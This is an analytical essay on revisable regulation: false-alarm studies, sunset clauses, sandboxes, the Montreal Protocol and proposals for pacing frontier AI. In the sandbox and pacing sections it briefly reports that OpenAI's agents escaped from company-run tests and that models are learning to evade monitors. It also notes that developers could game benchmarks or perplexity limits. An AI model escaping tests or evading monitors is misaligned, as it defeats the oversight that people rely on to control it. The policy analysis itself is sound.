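Individual cases show how large each kind of error can be, but not which is more common. Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often governments regulate something that turns out to be harmless. Their chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, appeared in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). An earlier volume in the series had covered only missed warnings. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they thought suitable.

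Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for alleged false alarms about health and the environment, and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. A few books by critics of regulation supplied most of their 88 cases. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action and scientists were now at least 67 per cent confident that the suspected risk did not exist.

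| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Nobody regulated the suspected risk | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk increased another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, and that fear of them should not prevent precaution where it is warranted. The finding is useful against the critics whose lists of supposed false alarms they checked. Those lists wrongly included acid rain and the link between passive smoking and lung cancer.

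The finding does not show how often early rules are mistaken. Critics choose cases that are famous or that suit their argument, so the 88 cases are not a fair sample of precautionary rules, and nobody knows how many such rules there were. The cases in the earlier volume are not a fair sample either, because its editors chose them as examples of missed warnings. Comparing the two collections therefore cannot show which error is more common.

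The definition also keeps the number of false alarms low, since scientists can seldom show that something is harmless. Genetically modified organisms, for example, count as undecided despite the European Commission's reassuring conclusion in 2010. If all 32 undecided cases had led to rules and later proved harmless, the false alarms would rise from 4 of 88 to 36 of the 77 regulated cases, or 47 per cent. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the result depends on the undecided cases. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

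A rule can also be a mistake when the risk is real. The American ban on additives that cause cancer in animals can apply to a real but tiny danger, and such a case would not be a false alarm under Hansen and Tickner's definition. A list of known disputes also can't include products that companies never developed because they expected a regulator to refuse them.

Only two of the four confirmed false alarms involved a restriction on a product. The United States required a warning label on saccharin in 1977, after it caused bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that scientists now think is irrelevant to people. The FDA was also reluctant to approve irradiated food. It withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, after animal studies seemed to show harm, and did not allow irradiated spices until 1983.

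In the other two cases, the government overreacted without banning anything. In 1971 it encouraged farmers to plant extra maize because it expected a plant disease to return in force. In 1976 it tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu after an outbreak among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey. About 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. By mid-December the authorities had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but others thought it would then take too long to distribute.

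False alarms may also be rare because regulators demand strong proof before acting. Hansen and Tickner suggest that agencies concentrate on avoiding false alarms and so miss more real dangers. If so, the small number of false alarms they found is a poor guide to what would happen if agencies acted sooner. Suppose 20 of 100 suspected hazards are real. A regulator that demands strong proof acts on six, raising one false alarm and missing 15 real hazards. A regulator that demands less proof acts on 40, raising 22 false alarms and missing two real hazards. The second regulator does better only if a missed hazard does more than about 1.6 times as much damage as a false alarm.

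The damage from a false alarm depends partly on how long the measure lasts. Hansen and Tickner think people can catch over-regulation quickly, and the swine flu programme stopped within nine months of President Ford announcing it. But the saccharin label requirement lasted 23 years, until Congress repealed it in 2000.

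## Rules designed to be revised

The 1977 law that required the saccharin label also barred the FDA from banning the sweetener for 18 months, to give scientists time for more research. Congress kept extending the delay until the FDA withdrew its proposed ban in 1991. Legislators who know they are acting in ignorance can likewise write into any early rule a date or an event that brings it up for revision. Such a provision can fail because nobody can measure the event, or because the people in charge do nothing when it happens.

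| Device | What triggers revision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | A date | The legislature |
| Supervised trial | The results of the trial | The regulator, or the legislature if the law itself must change |
| Scheduled scientific review | An expert report, due at fixed intervals | The governments or agency in charge of the rule |
| Conditional rule | A measured capability or risk | A regulator or outside assessors |

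### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a rule expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, Yale law professor Roberta Romano argues that Congress should add one to every financial law it passes in a crisis. Romano says legislators feel they must act before anyone understands what went wrong, so they adopt ready-made proposals, often designed for other problems, and then find the result very hard to correct. Romano calls this pattern an "Iron Law" in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*. Congress took decades to repeal the 1933 law that separated commercial from investment banking, despite wide agreement that it was flawed. It took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from a costly audit requirement in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which it had passed in 2002 after a series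 of accounting scandals.

If a law has an expiry date, deadlock in the legislature ends the law instead of preserving it. In the earlier example of a repeal bill that has to clear four steps, a mistaken law with no expiry date survives about three times in four. But if laws expire and renewal has to clear the same four steps, a good law lapses about three times in four. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, rejected sunset clauses because a minority in Congress could end a programme that most members supported. Romano suggests limiting debate on the renewal bill so that a minority cannot block it.

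She also wants to make the review hard to skip. The original law would set the criteria for judging whether it had worked. After five or six years, a panel of independent experts would recommend repeal, renewal or revision. If the responsible committees did nothing, the full House and Senate would still vote on the recommendation. She expects that without these requirements, legislators would renew the law as a formality because the voters who demanded it would have moved on.

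John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, objects that financial companies would control the review, because they stay organised after the crisis and ordinary investors do not. Romano replies that unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers regularly lobby on these laws, and that any one group would find it harder to control public hearings than an agency's technical rule-making. Coffee also thinks that regulators repair most bad laws without needing a sunset clause. Romano is more convincing on this point, because Coffee's main example of a quick repair, the Sarbanes-Oxley audit requirement, took eight years and an act of Congress to fix. Coffee's objection about industry control is harder to dismiss for AI, where a few companies hold most of the relevant expertise.

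Legislatures have often renewed temporary laws without much review. Congress created a temporary tax credit for business research in 1981, extended it more than a dozen times, and made it permanent in 2015. It also set an expiry date for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives. When the agency's authorisation ran out in 2013, Congress kept funding the agency without renewing the authorisation.

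American states have tried harder. In the late 1970s, 35 of them passed laws requiring reviews of state agencies. By Romano's account, the reviews closed some agencies, though no major ones, and improved the way others worked. Several states then stopped because their legislators, many of them part-time, could not complete so many reviews. Texas has continued and has abolished more than 80 agencies since 1977, but in over half of those cases it moved the work to another agency. *Sunset Legislation in the States*, a study for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, describes sunset review as a bargaining tool that legislatures use to reduce the governor's influence over agencies. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Clauses Lead to Political Power Plays, but Some Good Government* treats better government as a possible side effect of that contest for influence.

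The USA PATRIOT Act had both routine extensions and a real review. Congress passed it weeks after the September 2001 attacks and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It kept an expiry date on the power to demand business records, and extended that power several times with little change. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. When the power next expired, in June 2015, Congress restored it only in a form that ended the bulk collection. Congress let the power lapse in 2020. The expiry date forced a decision in 2015, but the information that changed the outcome came from a leak rather than a review.

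Because a sunset clause takes effect on a set date, it requires no measurement and fails only when legislators do not use the opportunity to reconsider the rule. For AI, the date is hard to choose. Five or six years is a long time in a field where EU legislators had to add a chapter to the AI Act within three years of the first draft. But with a one-year term, a review panel would have hardly any evidence from enforcement, and legislators would be negotiating the next renewal almost as soon as they had finished the last.

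### Supervised trials

In a regulatory sandbox, companies test a new product on real customers while a regulator watches, and they sometimes get temporary exemptions from particular rules. The regulator can find out which rules are unnecessary and which are missing before it sets rules for everyone.

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), opened an early and widely copied sandbox in 2016. Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr, Leonardo Gambacorta and Ouarda Merrouche studied its effect on the companies that took part. Because the FCA admitted companies in groups, the economists could compare those already inside with those that entered later. After entering, companies raised about 15 per cent more capital, and their chance of raising any capital rose by half. They were also more likely to survive and to file patents. The economists think the sandbox gave investors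 better information about the companies and reduced the cost of dealing with regulation.

That is good evidence that sandboxes help companies. But the study measured funding, not what the FCA learned or whether it changed any rules as a result. Investors may have treated admission as a sign of official approval, whatever the trial later found. The FCA's own report on the first year has a little more about learning. The agency had accepted 50 of 146 applicants and found, for instance, that banks were refusing to open accounts for some of them. From this the FCA learned about the obstacles that start-ups face, but little about the harm their products might do.

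Small trials often miss rare harms. If a product seriously harms one customer in 100, a trial with 1,000 customers will almost certainly reveal it. If it harms one in 10,000, the trial has only about a 10 per cent chance of including anyone harmed.

The AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox. The original deadline was August 2026, but countries now have until 2 August 2027, according to the European Parliament's researchers. Spain started early, admitting 12 AI systems to a pilot in 2025 and publishing 16 guides to complying with the Act at the end of that year, based on lessons from the pilot. In September 2026 the Commission proposed common principles for sandboxes in every industry. Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) describes this non-binding proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Member states agreed on the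 principles in early December, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

A company that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act, though it remains liable for any damage. The authority can stop a trial that proves dangerous. It must report every year on what it has learned, including any changes it thinks the Act needs, but EU legislators do not have to respond. So the trials could produce good evidence for years without changing the law. They are also unlikely to cover the dangers that worried officials most in 2026, because companies choose whether to apply, and OpenAI's agents escaped from tests the company was running by itself.

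### Scheduled review: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is probably the most successful early rule designed to be revised. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. When governments signed the Protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole. A research team announced some of the decisive measurements two weeks later.

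The first cuts were modest. Rich countries agreed to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by 1999. They agreed only to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries got ten more years to comply. Under those terms, ozone-destroying chlorine in the upper atmosphere would have kept rising well into this century.

The Montreal Protocol required expert panels to report at least every four years, beginning in 1990, on the state of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss and the available substitutes. After a report, governments can tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers, through a procedure called an adjustment. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can bind every member, including those that voted against the change. National parliaments do not have to ratify an adjustment, so one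 slow or reluctant country cannot hold it up. Adding a new chemical is harder because it takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

Governments soon used the procedure. In 1990 they agreed that rich countries would stop using CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. By the early 2020s countries had phased out almost 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls, and the scientific panel expected the ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

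The panels report on a fixed schedule, so a review can begin without anyone having to prove there is a crisis. The limits are set in tonnes of particular chemicals, which makes compliance easy to measure, and scientists can check it by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the rise to eastern China. Emissions soon fell.

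Governments also had good reasons to act on the reports. The panel on substitutes included engineers from the industries that used CFCs, who knew which substitutes worked. DuPont, the largest producer, decided in 1988 to stop making CFCs and expected to sell substitutes. Companies had more reason to develop substitutes once the first cuts were law, and each new one made the next cut cheaper. The early rule helped produce the knowledge that governments needed to tighten it.

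The Protocol is weaker evidence against the fear that early rules will be too strict or aimed at the wrong thing, because its first version targeted the right chemicals but was too lenient, and adjustments have almost always tightened it. The recombinant DNA guidelines are a better response to the fear of strictness, since officials loosened them as reassuring evidence came in.

The International AI Safety Report plays a role similar to that of the Protocol's panels, but no body of governments can respond to it by voting to change a limit. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, tells the Commission to consider once a year whether its lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing, which is a much weaker duty than voting on a change. The EU's first large revision of the Act followed pressure over missing standards and did not come out of this annual review. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and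 a Frozen Problem*, calls the revision's changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only gave itself more time. This is a little harsh, given the new ban on nudification apps, but mostly fair for the high-risk rules.

### Conditional rules

A conditional rule applies only once somebody finds that a technology has reached a stated level of capability or risk. It suits legislators who do not know whether or when a danger will appear, because they can pass the rule early and it costs companies little if the danger never appears. But its effectiveness depends on how accurately the capability or risk is measured.

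The most detailed proposals for AI come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimates Li Gan used. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (August 2026) described four ways for the US government to slow down its leading AI companies. They had worked on the ideas for less than a week and called them tentative. Some of the limits would apply from the start and change as measurements came in. The last column of the table follows Gan's account of what a regulator would have to observe.

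| Rule | Example | When it would change | What a regulator must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power goes to serving customers | When the government is ready to enforce another of these rules | That no computing power trains or improves models |
| Compute shares | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | As measured capabilities rise | What the company uses its computing power for |
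| Older models only | AI research may use only models that finished training nine months ago | Automatically, as models age | Which models the researchers use |
| Risk limit | Less than 1% existential risk a month for each company | As assessors revise their estimates | The risk itself |

Regulators could check the compute shares fairly easily. To avoid arguments about which work counts as safety research, a company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the computing power it set aside for that research. It would then have little reason to secretly use that share for capabilities work, because its rivals could copy the results. The government would raise or lower the shares according to how capable the models had become, perhaps using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Lifland and colleagues want some of the tests kept private so that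 companies cannot train their models to pass them. Even so, models can outgrow a set of tests within months, as happened with METR's tests in early 2026.

Lifland and colleagues think the risk limit would be the best of the four if officials ran it well. A company could move faster whenever it made a strong case that doing so was safe, so it would gain from finding safer methods. But they admit that this rule is "less robust to government malice and/or incompetence" because assessing risk is subjective.

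A limit of 1 per cent a month is less strict than it may sound. A company that used its full allowance would run a risk of about 11 per cent over a year, and three such companies together would run about 30 per cent. A first year without a catastrophe would also be weak evidence that the assessors were right. A company whose true risk was 3 per cent a month would still have a 69 per cent chance of getting through that year without one, compared with 89 per cent if its risk were 1 per cent. An official who began by thinking the two equally likely would, after a quiet year, raise the probability that the risk was 1 per cent only from 50 to 56 per cent.

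Banking regulators have already tried basing limits on expert estimates of risk. International rules known as Basel II let banks use their own risk ratings to calculate how much capital they needed to absorb losses. Romano describes this as an "utter failure" in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. The AI Futures Project would use outside assessors, who have less reason to favor the company. But they would have no record of AI catastrophes to work from, whereas bankers had long records of past losses.

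In November two of the project's members, Larsen and Dean (2026), tried to make the measurement more concrete. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they proposed that companies log everything they use their computing power for and publish the totals, with an independent auditor checking them. Companies would then limit capability research to, say, 15 per cent of their computing power. They roughly estimate that starting this in January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by a year. They count any computing that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety, and say they cannot define this category precisely.

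Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree not to go beyond a certain level of "perplexity and other measurements" until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure usually means a more capable model. Pachocki pointed out that the figure is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements made after the first stage of training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could cheat. For instance, a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and its perplexity on ordinary text would make it look less capable than it was. They still think the limit would be better than nothing. Lifting it would require somebody to decide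 that the milestone had been reached, which is hard if models are learning to evade monitors.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what slowing down AI would mean in practice. He divides the proposals into limits on inputs such as computing power, safety standards that a company must meet before going further, and speed limits on progress itself. He thinks a lasting policy would need all three, one after another. He says limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but they also seem fairly easy to game. This is a serious problem for the compute shares, since a company has a strong incentive to classify borderline work as something other than capability research.

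Leicht also doubts that governments can react in time. Passing a bill may take longer than developing a new generation of models, and much could go wrong between two quarterly reports. A conditional rule avoids some of this delay because legislators have already agreed what will happen when its condition is met. Officials still have to notice that it has been met and be prepared to act. When the Commission gained its power to demand access to the most capable models in August, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A regulator would always want to enforce the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, but could not do so without enough staff to collect the evidence.

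Despite these objections, Leicht wants people to work out the details now. He expects American politicians to try to slow AI soon, whether or not anyone has found a good method. If nobody has, he thinks they will use a blunt one, such as shutting down a company or two, banning new models, or making companies devote all their computing power to customers. The AI Futures Project uses this last measure as its example of how to enforce a temporary pause, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both think it would be a poor long-term policy, and Lifland and colleagues would accept it only as a stopgap.

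A fixed waiting period requires much less measurement. Dario Amodei proposes making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait. An inspector would need to check only the dates when the model was ready and when researchers began using it. But the wait would be as long for a safe model as for a dangerous one, unless the law also specified what must happen if testers find a problem during that time.

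### Investment and lobbying

Rules that keep changing make it harder for companies to plan. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the AI Act as a space for perpetual experimentation and argues that this makes the Act less stable. If this is right, a revisable rule could cause some of the damage it was designed to avoid, because companies would put off the investments through which people learn about a technology.

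The economist Ariel Dora Stern measured one effect of regulatory uncertainty in a 2017 study of high-risk medical devices in the United States. The first company to seek FDA approval for a new type of device waited about 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer than companies that followed with similar devices. She estimated that this delay added at least 7 per cent to the cost of bringing a device to market. Small companies were less likely to go first, perhaps because the extra cost was harder for them to bear.

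The extra wait had little to do with how new the technology was. Approval became noticeably faster once the FDA published objective guidelines on the evidence it wanted for that type of device. Stern's study is therefore evidence against unclear rules more than against changing rules, since publishing the guidelines was itself a change that helped. Her findings are most worrying for a limit on existential risk, because a company could not tell in advance which arguments the assessors would accept. Dean Ball made a similar complaint about the American testing programme in 2026.

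Romano distinguishes between these kinds of uncertainty in finance. She blames the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 crisis, for leaving regulators to write 400 further rules. Regulators had missed 104 deadlines by the law's first anniversary, and nobody could estimate what a rule would cost until it existed. She is much less worried about expiry dates, because financial companies invented many new derivatives while the CFTC itself had an expiry date. But she adds that financial firms can usually complete their plans within a few years, unlike companies that develop drugs. AI companies can change a product within weeks, but they pay for data centres over many years, so a rule that might suddenly limit how they use computing power could discourage them more than an expiry date discouraged traders.

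Scholars disagree about whether temporary laws attract more lobbying. An interest group has to fight for a temporary law each time it comes up for renewal, which gives legislators a reason to keep the law temporary so they can collect more campaign contributions. But a law that may soon expire is worth less to the group, so the group may spend less on getting it passed. Companies restricted by a rule can also use each revision to weaken it, and they will often know more than the officials revising it.

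Legislators can limit both problems by deciding in advance when a rule may change and what evidence will count, while leaving open how strict it will be. After 1987, CFC producers knew which chemicals the treaty covered and roughly when the next reports were due, but not how large the next cut would be. For AI, the reports would have to come every few months instead of every four years, which would give companies less time to plan and regulators less time to check the evidence.
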